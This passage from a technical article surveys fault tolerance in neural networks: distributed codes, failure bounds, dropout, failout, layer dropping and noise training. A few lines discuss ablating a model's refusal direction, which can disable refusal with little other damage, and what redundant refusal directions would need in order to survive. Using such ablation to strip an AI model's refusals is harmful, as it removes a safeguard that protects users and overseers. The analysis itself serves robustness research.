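| At least 0.8 | 90% | 99.9% |
| At least 0.9 | 90% | 58% |
| At least 0.95 | 90% | 6% |

The word network belongs near the top of this table because a partial pattern was usually enough for it. A task that needs nearly the full signal does worse when the information is spread over many units than when it is not.

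The benefit also depends on the units failing independently. If the 100 units sit on ten chips and whole chips fail with probability 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 0.03 to 0.095. If all the units sit on one chip, it is 0.3, the same as without spreading.

Independent weight errors average out, as failures do. A relative error of 15% on each weight, the level in Feng and colleagues' analog-chip experiment, changes the signal by about 0.15 in the local version and 0.015 in the distributed one. Noise added to the activations does not average out here. If each unit receives noise of standard deviation σ, the next layer receives 0.1 × √100 × σ = σ, the same as with a single unit. Making each of the 100 units output 1 and lowering the weights to 0.01 would reduce the noise to σ/10, but making the single local unit output 10 and reading it with a weight of 0.1 would reduce it by the same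 amount. Stronger activations protect against this kind of noise whether one unit or many carry them.

Directional ablation defeats both versions. In the distributed version, the signal lies along the direction r = (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1), which has length 1. The component of h along r is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so

h′ = h − (h·r)r = h − r = (0, 0, …, 0)

In the local version, the direction is the one unit, and removing it also leaves zero. Spreading the signal over 100 units didn't protect it, because they carried it along only one direction. This damage doesn't require any unit to fail, and in a real layer the same 100 units would go on carrying other features.

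### Spread over units is not redundancy over directions

Information is redundant when several carriers hold it and any one of them is enough. The distributed version of the example isn't redundant, since each unit carries only 1% of the signal. For a feature to survive directional ablation, the layer has to hold it along more than one direction, and adding a second copy may not achieve this.

Suppose a layer records a feature along two perpendicular directions, with values (1, 1) when the feature is present and (0, 0) when it is absent. Removing the first direction leaves (0, 1), so the second copy survives. But the two copies always change together, so the feature lies along the diagonal. Removing the diagonal turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), which erases both copies.

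The copies have to vary separately to prevent this. Suppose the feature produces (1, 0.2) on some inputs and (0.2, 1) on others. Removing the diagonal direction leaves (0.4, −0.4) or (−0.4, 0.4). A later layer that adds up only the positive values still outputs 0.4 in both cases, and zero when the feature is absent. An attacker would have to remove a second direction to delete the feature. Redundant refusal directions, which a later section covers, have to meet the same condition.

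Redundant copies protect best against damage that stays within one of them. In the brain, lesions on both sides can be catastrophic even when the same total amount of damage on one side would often do little. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues reproduced this difference in a distributed network. Damage distorted and weakened activity on the affected side. When only one side was damaged, the weakening reduced its influence relative to the intact side.

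A network can be redundant without having idle units. Kulakov and colleagues cite an experiment by Carter and Segee in which pruning, the removal of unimportant parts, generally did not make networks much less tolerant. If idle units had been the source of the tolerance, removing them should have reduced it. Von Seelen and Mallot similarly argued that a network uses all its resources, so its redundancy is not a reserve kept for failures.

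### How many failures a network is guaranteed to survive

Even a small network can fail in too many ways to test them all. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) gives the example of a satellite chip with 150 units that may lose 50 of them over ten years. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ possible combinations of 50 lost units, and each would need testing on every input.

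El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, instead calculated a guarantee from the network's weights and layout. They make these assumptions:

- Signals pass through the network layer by layer, in one direction.
- Each unit's output stays between 0 and 1, and its response curve is never steeper than a constant K (1/4 for the standard sigmoid curve).
- Any units may fail, a failed unit outputs zero, and nobody retrains the network afterwards.
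- The intact network's largest error, ε′, is smaller than the error the task allows, ε.

With one hidden layer, the network is certain to survive any set of failures up to

N_fail ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_max

where w_max is the largest weight between the hidden layer and the output. The reason is simple. A failed unit takes away its activation times its weight, which is at most 1 × w_max, and the losses together must not exceed the slack ε − ε′.

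In the example, suppose each of the 100 units outputs 1 and has a weight of 0.01. If the intact network has no error and the task allows an error of 0.1, the network is guaranteed to tolerate any ten failures. The local version, which has a single weight of 1, is not guaranteed to tolerate even one.

Uneven weights sharply reduce the guarantee. Suppose one unit contributes 0.1 and the other 99 share the remaining 0.9, about 0.009 each. The bound now guarantees survival of only one failure. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call their bound tight because the worst case can occur, and in this example losing the heavy unit and any other unit does exceed the limit. But 90% of the ways to lose ten units leave the heavy unit intact and remove only about 0.09 in total, so the bound greatly understates how many failures the network can typically survive.

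In a deeper network, the error from a failed unit passes through every later layer. If f_l units fail in layer l, the total error is at most

E = Σ_l f_l · w_out · Π_m K(N_m − f_m)w_m

The product runs over the hidden layers m after layer l. N_m is the number of units in layer m, w_m is the largest weight leading into it, and w_out is the largest weight leading to the output. The network tolerates the damage if E is smaller than ε − ε′.

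In a network with four hidden layers of 100 units, weights of at most 0.1, and K = 1/4, each later layer can multiply an error by 0.25 × 100 × 0.1 = 2.5.

| Layer of the single failed unit | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible error | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.56 |

The target function only takes values between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1.56 guarantees nothing about the first layer. With weights of at most 0.02, the factor would be 0.5, and errors would shrink on their way to the output. Depth is harmful only when this factor exceeds 1.

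The bound becomes looser with each layer because it assumes that every connection has the largest weight, every unit responds at its steepest point, and all the errors add up in the same direction. If the weights in the example had random signs, most errors would cancel, and the typical factor per layer would be √100 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.25. A failure in the first layer would then typically change the output by about 0.0016, a thousandth of the bound.

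Units that send wrong values are more dangerous than units that stop sending values. Without a limit on those wrong values, one faulty unit in the last hidden layer can change the output by any amount, so no network can tolerate even one. If the values cannot exceed C, the error bound is C times E. Many current networks use units with no upper limit on their output, and El Mhamdi and colleagues extend the formula to them by using the largest activation in each layer. The formula still covers only a plain stack of layers, so it doesn't apply directly to a transformer, which has a residual stream and attention.

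The same team also estimated average damage by using the average weight instead of the largest. They experimented on random networks and classifiers of handwritten digits, and concluded that robust networks have small, evenly distributed weights. Dropout encourages such weights through a penalty derived in the next section. Their recommendation to use deep networks when K is above 1 is harder to accept, because in their own formula a larger K makes errors grow faster with each added layer.

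### The price in capacity

A simple way to make a network with one hidden layer more fault-tolerant is to replace each hidden unit with ten copies and divide the output weights by ten. The network computes the same function and is guaranteed to tolerate ten times as many failures, but it needs ten times as many hidden units.

Distributed codes can provide tolerance more cheaply, as a calculation by Hinton and colleagues shows. In their scheme, each middle unit responds to a set of w words and supports every feature of meaning that any of those words has. Each word activates u middle units, and a feature switches on only if all of them support it. If a proportion p of words have a given feature, the chance that it switches on wrongly is

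f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

With w = 20, u = 10 and p = 0.01, this probability is about 1 in 40 million. The code is also compact, since 500 units can represent 1,000 words, half as many units as a local code needs. But a single missing connection can stop a correct feature from switching on. Hinton and colleagues suggested requiring support from fewer units, and adding units to make up for the extra false features. The table extends their calculation to show how many extra units this would take.

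| Missing connections tolerated per feature | Active units per word | Chance of a false feature | Units for 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 in 40 million | 500 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 820,000 | 500 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 in 2,800 | 500 |
| 3 | 17 | 1 in 110 million | 850 |

The distributed code needs 70% more units to tolerate three missing connections without extra errors. A local code would need four copies of every word's unit, or 4,000 units in all. The distributed code needs fewer extra units because its active units provide a check on one another. But it relies on features being rare. If half of all words had a given feature, almost every middle unit would support it, and the code would fail even without damage.

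Superposition means packing more features than units into a layer, as in the code with 1,000 words in 500 units. A layer of 100 units has at most 100 directions at right angles to each other, so any further features must overlap with others. Suppose each feature is a random pattern of +0.1 and −0.1 over the 100 units. Two such patterns typically overlap by about 0.1, so reading one feature also picks up some of every other active feature. With four others active, this interference has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √4 = 0.2.

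Unit failures make the problem worse. The table uses a normal approximation to estimate how often a feature of size 1 would read below 0.5 and go undetected.

| Units in the layer | Other active features | Units failing | Features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10% | practically none |
| 100 | 4 | none | 0.6% |
| 100 | 4 | 10% | 1.9% |
| 200 | 4 | 10% | 0.2% |

A feature that is active alone is still easily detected after the failures. In a crowded layer, interference from other active features has already removed much of the margin, and the same failures triple the number of misses. Doubling the number of units or halving the number of other active features more than makes up for the damage. A network trained under random failures should therefore reach a lower error with less overlap between features, which requires representing fewer features or using more units.

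Directional ablation remains precise even in a crowded layer. Removing one feature's direction deletes that feature completely, but weakens another feature with an overlap of 0.1 by only 0.1², or 1%. This helps explain how removing the refusal direction can disable refusal without badly damaging the rest of a model. Protecting one important feature with three separate directions would take up only two extra directions, but protecting every feature this way would leave room for only 33 features at right angles in a layer of 100 units.

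## Training with units, heads and layers switched off at random

A network can learn to tolerate the loss of some of its parts if it trains with parts missing. At each step, the training program switches off a random selection of units, runs the network without them, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If the output depends heavily on one unit, the error is large whenever that unit is off, so training gradually shifts the weights towards values that work without it.

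### Early training with simulated faults

Séquin and Clay proposed this method in 1990, about two decades before dropout, to make networks tolerate hardware faults. Judd and Munro, in *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, tested it on a network with 8 inputs, 30 hidden units and 8 outputs. One input was on at a time, and the network had to switch on the matching output. During training, each hidden unit misfired with a fixed probability, and a misfire reversed the sign of its output. Reversing the sign changes the next layer's sum twice as much as zeroing the unit would. They trained four networks with misfire probabilities of 0, 5%, 10% and 30%, then tested each over a wide range of misfire probabilities. Networks trained with more misfires performed better under faults. Training also converged faster with a misfire probability of 5% to 15% than with none.

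Training with misfires had moved the hidden patterns for different inputs further apart. Suppose the patterns for two inputs consist of values near +1 and −1 and differ in five units. After any two misfires, the damaged pattern differs from the correct one in two units and from the other in at least three, so the next layer can still distinguish the two inputs. Both the average and the smallest distance between patterns grew with the misfire probability until that probability approached 50%, where a unit's sign carries no information.

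Networks can also adapt to which failures can occur together. In another experiment, Judd and Munro divided six hidden units into two halves and allowed at most one misfire in each half. The network learned to store three copies of one binary digit in each half, so at least two of the three copies were always right. This let it represent four inputs, whereas six units can represent only two if the two misfires can occur in any of them. The network needed two extra fault-free units to read the code. The code would fail if both misfires occurred in the same half, because two of the three copies there would be wrong.

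Segee and Carter (1994), in *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks*, found that fault training dramatically improved radial basis function networks, in which each hidden unit responds to inputs near one point, but only marginally improved multilayer perceptrons, the ordinary layered kind. Judd and Munro's network was also a multilayer perceptron, but it may have gained more because it had spare capacity, with 30 hidden units for only eight patterns.

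Neti, Schneider and Young (1992) made tolerance a constraint instead of switching units off at random. They solved a large optimization problem to find weights that kept the error acceptable after the loss of a hidden unit. Such methods can guarantee tolerance to the failures they include, but *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* notes that they need far more computation than simple penalties on the weights. Checking every single-unit failure in a layer of 1,000 units takes 1,000 extra runs per update, while random faults require no extra runs.

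### The dropout algorithm

*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) uses almost the same procedure, but to prevent overfitting, which happens when a network fits its training examples too closely and does poorly on new ones. Averaging the predictions of many networks reduces overfitting but is slow. Dropout approximates this average with a single network, because each random selection of units is a smaller network that shares its weights with the others.

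With a dropout rate of p, the usual version works as follows:

1. For each hidden unit i, draw a mask value mᵢ, which is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise.
2. Replace the unit's activation hᵢ with mᵢhᵢ/(1 − p).
3. Compute the output and the error, and update the weights that took part.
4. Draw new masks for the next example.
5. After training, use all the units with no masks and no rescaling.

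Dividing the surviving activations by 1 − p keeps each unit's average contribution the same as without dropout. The small network from the first section has activations (1, 1.5, 1), output weights (2, 2, −1) and an output of 4. At p = 0.5, dropping only the second unit gives (2, 0, 2) and an output of 2, while dropping nothing gives (2, 3, 2) and an output of 8. The average over all eight possible masks is 4. The original version of dropout leaves the surviving activations unchanged during training and multiplies the weights by 1 − p afterwards, so that each unit's contribution matches its average during training.

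### Why dropout spreads the load

For a single linear unit, dropout is equivalent to adding a penalty on the weights. Let the unit's intact output be y = Σwᵢxᵢ and the target be t. With dropout on its inputs, the output becomes

ŷ = Σ wᵢxᵢmᵢ/(1 − p)

The average of mᵢ/(1 − p) is 1, so the average of ŷ is y. The variance of mᵢ is p(1 − p), so the variance of mᵢ/(1 − p) is p(1 − p)/(1 − p)² = p/(1 − p). The masks are independent, which means that the variances of the terms add up:

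Var(ŷ) = p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

The average squared error is the squared error of the average output plus this variance:

E[(t − ŷ)²] = (t − y)² + p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

Suppose p = 0.1 and the unit has ten identical inputs of size 1. The factor p/(1 − p) is then 0.111. The unit can produce an output of 1 with one weight of 1 and nine of zero, or with ten weights of 0.1.

| Weights | Sum of w²x² | Penalty |
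|---|---|---|
| One of 1, nine of 0 | 1 | 0.111 |
| Ten of 0.1 | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 | 0.011 |

Both choices give the same output when nothing is switched off, but the even one has a tenth of the penalty, so training moves towards it. This works only because the ten inputs carry the same information. If only one input carries something the task needs, training can't shift its weight to other inputs, and can reduce that weight only by making the output less accurate.

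El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, derive a similar quantity for deep networks. When failures are rare and each layer has many units that do similar work, the variance of the error is approximately

p · Σ (∂L/∂hᵢ · hᵢ)²

where L is the network's loss and ∂L/∂hᵢ is its sensitivity to unit i. For a linear unit, with the output in place of the loss, the term in brackets is wᵢxᵢ, as before. They added this sum directly to the training loss, without switching any units off, and obtained a resilience similar to that from dropout. This supports the view that dropout makes networks tolerant by evening out the units' contributions.

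In a classifier, dropout penalizes large weights less than the squared-error formula would. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) shows that the penalty stays bounded as one weight grows without limit. For example, a two-way classifier might have a single input of 1, a weight of 10 and a dropout probability of 0.1. When the input is present, the classifier is almost certainly right. When dropout removes it, the classifier gives both classes equal probability, and the loss is ln 2. The penalty is therefore about 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.07, and it would be about the same for a weight of 100. The squared-error formula gives 11.1 for the first weight and 1,111 for the second. A quadratic formula is still a good approximation for much of training. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) used one in place of dropout on text classification, with similar results. The approximation became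 less accurate only as the predictions became very confident.

Networks with small weights of similar size tend to survive more random damage. *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance* compared an overfitted network with one that had a penalty on its weights. The standard deviation of the weights was 0.45 in the overfitted network and 0.05 in the penalized one.

| Damage | Accuracy, overfitted | Accuracy, with penalty |
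|---|---|---|
| 50% of weights zeroed | 54.5% | 84.8% |
| 50% of convolutional filters zeroed | 51.4% | 79.9% |
| 60% of units zeroed | 69.1% | 93.5% |

The paper concludes that good generalization, meaning good performance on new examples, goes together with fault tolerance, and it uses the gap between training and test accuracy as a measure of tolerance. This is risky because, in work by Phatak that El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite, networks that generalized well were not always fault-tolerant. Dropout can also improve test accuracy by reducing overfitting, so a better score on an intact network does not show that the network will survive damage.

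### Rescaling when units will really fail

Standard dropout prepares a network for losses that are followed by rescaling. Broken hardware usually doesn't rescale the units that survive, so a network that has lost 10% of its units also has a signal about 10% weaker. Someone training for real failures can leave out the division by 1 − p. The average loss for the linear unit is then

(t − (1 − p)y)² + p(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

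The table shows the result of minimizing each version of the loss for ten identical inputs of size 1, a target of 1 and p = 0.1. The failures in the last two rows occur without rescaling.

| | Trained with rescaling | Trained without rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Intact output | 0.989 | 1.099 |
| Intact squared error | 0.0001 | 0.0098 |
| Average output with 10% failures | 0.890 | 0.989 |
| Average squared error with 10% failures | 0.0209 | 0.0110 |

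Training without rescaling nearly halves the error under failures, but it makes the intact network's output 10% too large. Rescaling is probably worth keeping in a device that almost always works, but not in one that usually has about a tenth of its units missing. If the hardware can detect how many units have failed, it can rescale the remaining ones at run time, which avoids having to choose.

### Choosing what to drop and how often

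Training should switch off together the components that are likely to fail together. If units fail individually, one random draw per unit is enough. To prepare a network for losing an attention head, a single draw has to switch off the head's whole output, because dropping units independently will almost never do this. If a head outputs 64 numbers and each drops out independently with probability 0.1, all 64 drop out together with probability 10⁻⁶⁴.

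The expected failure rate is a sensible starting point for the dropout rate. A layer of 100 units with 10% dropout loses about 10 units at each training step, and it loses more than 20 in fewer than one step in a thousand. If the deployed network will lose 30 units, training at 10% almost never exposes it to that much damage.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested dropout rates close to the expected failure rate. They trained networks of about 100 units to recognize handwritten digits, using ten dropout rates between 0 and 6%, and repeated the experiment ten times. They then tested the networks with each first-layer unit failing with probability 5%. Networks trained with more dropout almost always had a smaller average error under failures. Ranking the networks by this error and by dropout rate gave a different order for only 5.6% of pairs. The rankings differed on 17.7% of pairs for accuracy under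 failures and 39.9% for accuracy without failures, which is close to the 50% expected of a random order.

Training near the failure rate therefore gave the best tolerance within the range they tested. But the highest rate was only 6%, so the experiment does not show whether 10% or 20% would have been better. Judd and Munro's results suggest that a network with plenty of spare units may benefit from training at a rate above the one at which its units will fail.

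### Failout: losing whole machines

When a network is spread over several machines, a crash in one of them removes many layers at once. In *ResiliNet*, Yousefpour, Nguyen and colleagues designed a version of dropout for this case, called failout. Their networks run along a chain of machines, from small devices near the sensors to a data centre. If one machine crashes, everything after it loses its input, so the researchers added links that carry a machine's output past the next machine.

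Machine i + 1 normally receives machine i's output, Yᵢ, but receives Yᵢ₋₁ through the detour if machine i fails. Failout crashes each machine at random during training, with one draw per machine for each batch of examples, so the later layers learn to work with the detour's output. Yousefpour and colleagues left out dropout's rescaling because machines may fail at a different rate in use than in training. When they tried scaling the links by the machines' survival probabilities, performance fell sharply.

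They tested this on a network that recognizes 12 physical activities from body sensors. Its ten hidden layers ran on four machines. The table compares networks without detours, with detours only, and with both detours and failout. The detours were always active in both networks that had them, so the last two columns differ only in the training.

| Machines lost | Neither | Detours only | Detours and failout |
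|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| First | 8.0% | 64.4% | 97.4% |
| Second | 8.0% | 22.5% | 94.3% |
| Third | 8.1% | 92.5% | 97.7% |
| First and second | 7.9% | 8.2% | 8.0% |

Failout made the detours much more useful and did not lower intact accuracy. Without failout, a network with detours did only slightly better than guessing after losing its second machine, and failout restored most of its accuracy. But when two neighbouring machines fail, the detours break too, so no information gets through and training cannot help. Failout also did not help without detours. When failures were frequent, a failout-trained network with its detours disconnected averaged 55.6% accuracy, about the same as a network with neither failout nor detours. With all three detours connected, the average rose to 90.6%.

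Always-active detours take up bandwidth, so Yousefpour and colleagues also tested a version that uses them only when a machine fails. It averaged 97.0% under ordinary failure rates, compared with 97.4% for the always-active version. It was less reliable on MobileNet, an image classifier, where it reached 59.2% with the second of three machines lost, compared with 62.8% for a network with always-active detours and no failout.

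The best failout rate depended on the network. The next table gives average accuracy on small images for MobileNet and for ResNet-18, which has a residual stream. Under frequent failures, the first machine fails 20% of the time and the second 15%. The matched row shows networks trained with failout at those same rates.

| Failout rate | MobileNet, no failures | MobileNet, frequent failures | ResNet-18, no failures | ResNet-18, frequent failures |
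|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.2% | 70.3% | 91.9% | 78.8% |
| 10% | 88.5% | 73.2% | 91.4% | 77.0% |
| 30% | 87.8% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 77.0% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 79.4% | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Matched | not measured | 77.5% | not measured | 78.6% |

MobileNet did best with a failout rate of 30%, well above the real failure rate. Training it at 5% instead lowered its accuracy by nearly ten points when failures were frequent. ResNet-18 gained nothing from higher rates, and its accuracy without failures was six points lower at 50% than at 5%. One likely reason for the difference is that this version of MobileNet has no connections that bypass its layers, whereas ResNet-18 does and may already cope with missing layers. Yousefpour and colleagues recommend tuning the rate for each network. They also warn that failout may lengthen training and that an existing network needs retraining before it can use the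 detours.

### Dropping whole layers

A residual stream provides detours around every layer, so removing a layer during training is easy. Write f for the layer's function and b for a random value of 0 or 1:

x_next = x + b·f(x)

When b is 0, the stream passes through unchanged. Huang and colleagues introduced this method for image classifiers in 2016 and called it stochastic depth. The probability of dropping a block increased linearly with depth, reaching 50% at the last block. In a network of 54 blocks, this leaves about 40 active on average, which shortens training. The method reduced the network's error on a set of small images from 6.41% to 5.25%.

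That improvement applies to the intact network. Veit and colleagues, also in 2016, deleted layers from trained residual networks and found that stochastic depth made them only slightly more resilient, because networks trained the ordinary way already tolerated losing individual layers. This agrees with the result for ResNet-18 above. Layer dropping adds the most tolerance where the architecture doesn't already provide it, or where the network has to lose many layers at once.

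LayerDrop (Fan, Grave and Joulin, 2019) drops transformer layers at random during training so that a user can later remove many of them, such as every second one, without retraining. The matching dropout rate for keeping r of N layers is 1 − r/N, or 50% for keeping 6 of 12. Fan and colleagues reported only a limited loss of performance in the reduced networks.

LayerSkip (Elhoushi et al., 2024) drops layers at random during training to make large language models faster. The dropout rate increases towards the last layers, and an additional loss trains the model to predict the next token from the output of earlier layers. The early layers can then draft several tokens, which the remaining layers check and correct. This made text generation up to 2.16 times as fast on a summarization task. Because the method prepares a model to stop early, it gives the model much less training in tolerating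 the loss of an early layer.

A comparison that favours layer dropping may also make it look more effective than it is. *No Train No Gain* (2023) examined a method that used layer dropping to train the language model BERT more efficiently. The original study made 186 passes through its training text, compared with 40 for the first BERT, and did not report how well an ordinary model would do with fewer passes. *No Train No Gain* found that layer dropping prevented overfitting on repeated text. That benefit mostly disappears when a model sees each text only once, as large language models typically do.

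### Ordered truncation

Some methods put the parts of a network in a fixed order and always drop them from the end. Nested dropout, which Rippel, Gelbart and Adams introduced in 2014, draws a random cut-off point at each step and switches off every unit after it. In a layer of four units with all cut-off points equally likely, the first unit is always on and the fourth is on in a quarter of the steps. Training therefore places the most useful information in the first units. For a simple linear network, Rippel and colleagues proved that the units end up in the same order as in principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much of the variation in the data they explain.

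Nested dropout has the opposite effect to ordinary dropout. With ten identical inputs and a target of 1, ordinary dropout favours ten equal weights, whereas nested dropout favours a single weight of 1 on the first input, because the output is then correct at every cut-off point. The resulting network can lose its last nine inputs without error, but its output drops to 0 if the first is removed.

Later methods use a few fixed cut-off points. Matryoshka Representation Learning (Kusupati and colleagues, 2022) trains a network's output vector so that its first 8 numbers can be used alone as a description of the input, as can its first 16, 32 and so on up to the full 2,048. On ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, it matched the accuracy of ordinary training with vectors up to 14 times smaller. MatFormer (Devvrit and colleagues, 2023) orders the hidden units of a transformer's MLPs in the same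 way. Smaller models extracted from a MatFormer language model with 850 million parameters, the smallest having 582 million, predicted text better than models of the same sizes trained separately. Google used the design in 2025 for Gemma 3n, which contains a smaller working model inside the full one.

These networks degrade gracefully when an engineer removes parts in the planned order, for example to fit a model on a phone. They have no protection against random hardware faults, which can affect the first units as easily as the last.

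### Dropout in language models

Developers of large language models have largely stopped using dropout in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a rate of 10%, but the developers of the first LLaMA models did not report using any. The reason is that pretraining usually goes through its data only once, which leaves little opportunity for overfitting. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had suggested setting the rate to zero for the first pass through the data and raising it only if the data had to be repeated.

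In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether single-epoch pretraining works better without dropout. They trained BERT and two models from the open Pythia family, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They compared no dropout with rates of 10% for BERT and 30% for Pythia, and also tried dropout for only the first 35% of training. The models without dropout predicted text better, and Pythia also became better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. After further training, BERT pretrained without dropout answered questions about a text more accurately and was marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout also did worse than none. In the larger Pythia model, a rate of 15% did less harm than 30%, but training was still slower and less stable than without dropout.

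Liu and colleagues then edited facts in the BERT models using MEND, which changes a model's weights, and ReFT, which changes its activations along a few directions. MEND succeeded slightly more often on the model trained without dropout, once that model had trained for long enough. ReFT worked equally well on both. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so a change to the weights is less likely to reach all of them.

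If this explanation is correct, dropout creates the kind of redundancy that helps a network survive damage, and also makes the network harder to edit as a side effect. But Liu and colleagues did not look for the copies or damage the models, and an edit might fail for other reasons. The ReFT result also suggests that any copies don't protect a fact from a change along a well-chosen direction. A direct test would remove the same numbers of units, heads and layers from models trained with and without dropout, and compare how their performance falls as more parts are removed. Liu and colleagues released their pretrained models, so others could run it.

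Dropout is still useful in fine-tuning, the shorter, later training on a specific task, which often repeats a small dataset. Liu and colleagues used dropout rates of 10% and 15% when they fine-tuned BERT, even for models pretrained without dropout.

Recent work on training over unreliable or distant machines has brought back the idea of dropping larger parts of a network. Such training divides a language model into pipeline stages, groups of consecutive layers that run on different machines. SkipPipe (Blagoev, Chen and Ersoy, 2025) reduces waiting time by letting each small batch of text skip some stages and pass through others in a different order. It shortened training steps by up to 55% in models with 500 million to 8 billion parameters. Running only half of a trained model worsened its perplexity by 7%. This is some of the clearest evidence that layer dropping can make a language model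 tolerate the loss of many layers, although the developers chose which stages to skip and did not search for the most harmful ones.

The same team's CheckFree method (2025) handles machine crashes that destroy a stage's weights during training. It replaces the lost weights with a weighted average of those in the two neighbouring stages and continues training. At failure rates of 5% to 10%, this reached the same quality over 12% sooner than restoring saved copies or computing everything twice. Averaging cannot replace the first or last stage, because each has only one neighbour. An extended version, CheckFree+, sometimes swaps the order of stages during training so that the neighbours of the first and last stages learn to perform the same functions.

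### Damage that random dropping does not cover

Random dropping gives no direct protection to parts that training never switches off. Yousefpour and colleagues assumed that the machine in the data centre would always be available, so they never switched it off in training, and their networks produce no answer without it. Language models often have their most sensitive units in the outer layers, where stopping early or averaging neighbours helps least. Designers should therefore include every part that could fail in the random dropping, or protect it in some other way, such as by running a second copy.

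Even if training drops every part at some point, it practically never drops the worst combination. At a dropout rate of 10%, a given set of three units disappears together about once in 1,000 steps. A given set of ten disappears about once in 10 billion steps, far more than any training run has. The average loss hardly changes if the network fails completely without those ten units, so training does almost nothing to fix the weakness. An attacker could still find the set by searching for it.

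Dropout also removes units rather than directions in activation space. The equal weights it favours still read the signal along a single direction, so ablating that direction can erase the signal.

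## Training with noise in weights and activations

Dropout prepares a network for missing units. Units on an analog chip rarely go missing, but their values are slightly wrong. Adding random errors to the network's weights or activations at every training step can prepare it for this too.

### The procedure

For noise in the weights, one training step works like this:

1. Draw a random error εᵢ for every weight wᵢ, usually from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
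2. Run a batch of examples through the network with the weights w + ε, and measure the loss.
3. Calculate how each weight should change to reduce that loss.
4. Apply the changes to the clean weights w and discard ε.

If the program kept the errors in the weights, they would add up, and after 10,000 steps each weight would typically have drifted by √10,000 × σ, or 100σ. Drawing new errors for every batch also stops the network from learning to cancel one particular set. After training, engineers load the clean weights onto the hardware, which adds its own noise.

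To put noise in the activations, the program adds ε to a layer's outputs instead of its weights. Dropout is a version of this that multiplies each activation by 0 or 1/(1 − p).

### Why noise favours flat regions

Let L(w) be the loss with weights w. For small errors, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + Σᵢ gᵢεᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss along weight i. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes change. The next step is to average over the noise. Each εᵢ averages zero, so the slope term disappears. The errors are independent, so the product εᵢεⱼ also averages zero unless i = j, in which case it averages σ². This leaves

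E[L(w + ε)] ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2) · Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ

The sum is the trace of the Hessian, or the total curvature of the loss around w. With σ = 0.1, a total curvature of 100 adds 0.5 to the loss, and a total curvature of 1 adds 0.005. The table compares two hypothetical solutions.

| | Sharp solution | Flat solution |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without noise | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total curvature | 100 | 1 |
| Average loss at σ = 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.200 |
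| Average loss at σ = 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.205 |

Training favours the flat solution over the sharp one only when the noise is strong enough, because the flat solution's loss is twice as high on perfect hardware. The noise level σ therefore determines how much clean performance training sacrifices for tolerance.

For the linear unit of the previous section, with output y = Σwᵢxᵢ, noise increases the average squared error by an amount that can be calculated exactly and depends on the type of noise.

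| Noise | Added to the squared error |
|---|---|
| Fixed size, on each input activation | σ² Σ wᵢ² |
| Fixed size, on each weight | σ² Σ xᵢ² |
| Proportional to each weight | σ² Σ wᵢ²xᵢ² |

The last row is the dropout penalty with σ² in place of p/(1 − p), so a dropout rate of 10% has the same effect here as proportional noise with σ = 0.33. The first row also favours many small weights over a few large ones. The second row does not contain the unit's own weights, but it penalizes large activations from the previous layer, which depend on that layer's weights. This fits a result that *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* cites, that training with weight noise or injected faults amounts to adding a penalty on squared weights.

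### Random noise and sharpness-aware minimization

Murray and Edwards reported in 1994 that weight noise during training improved both the performance and the fault tolerance of multilayer perceptrons. Researchers later applied the method to analog chips, training networks with noise that imitated a particular chip's. They generally assumed that training noise should match the noise the network would encounter in use. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg et al., 2026) tested that assumption and compared random noise with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM).

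SAM replaces the random error with a deliberately harmful one. It moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the update there, and applies it to the original weights. (The next section covers harmful changes to activations.)

The main experiments used ResNet-18 and small photographs in 100 classes. The test noise was proportional to the largest weight in each filter, with σ from 0.02 to 0.07. The table gives the percent accuracy under noise for the best setting of each method.

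| Training method | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.03 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.2 | 72.0 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| Random noise, constant | 77.7 | 76.3 | 71.0 | 61.4 |
| SAM, constant | 79.1 | 76.8 | 66.5 | 53.6 |
| Random noise, rising | 78.3 | 77.0 | 72.4 | 65.3 |
| SAM, rising | 79.5 | 77.6 | 68.1 | 60.2 |

SAM did best at the lowest noise level, and training with random noise did best at the two highest. At σ = 0.03 the two were too close to separate. All the figures are probably a little optimistic, because Jacobson and colleagues chose when to stop each run by its accuracy under noise on the test images. Stopping early matters even in ordinary training, where accuracy under noise began to fall while accuracy without noise was still improving.

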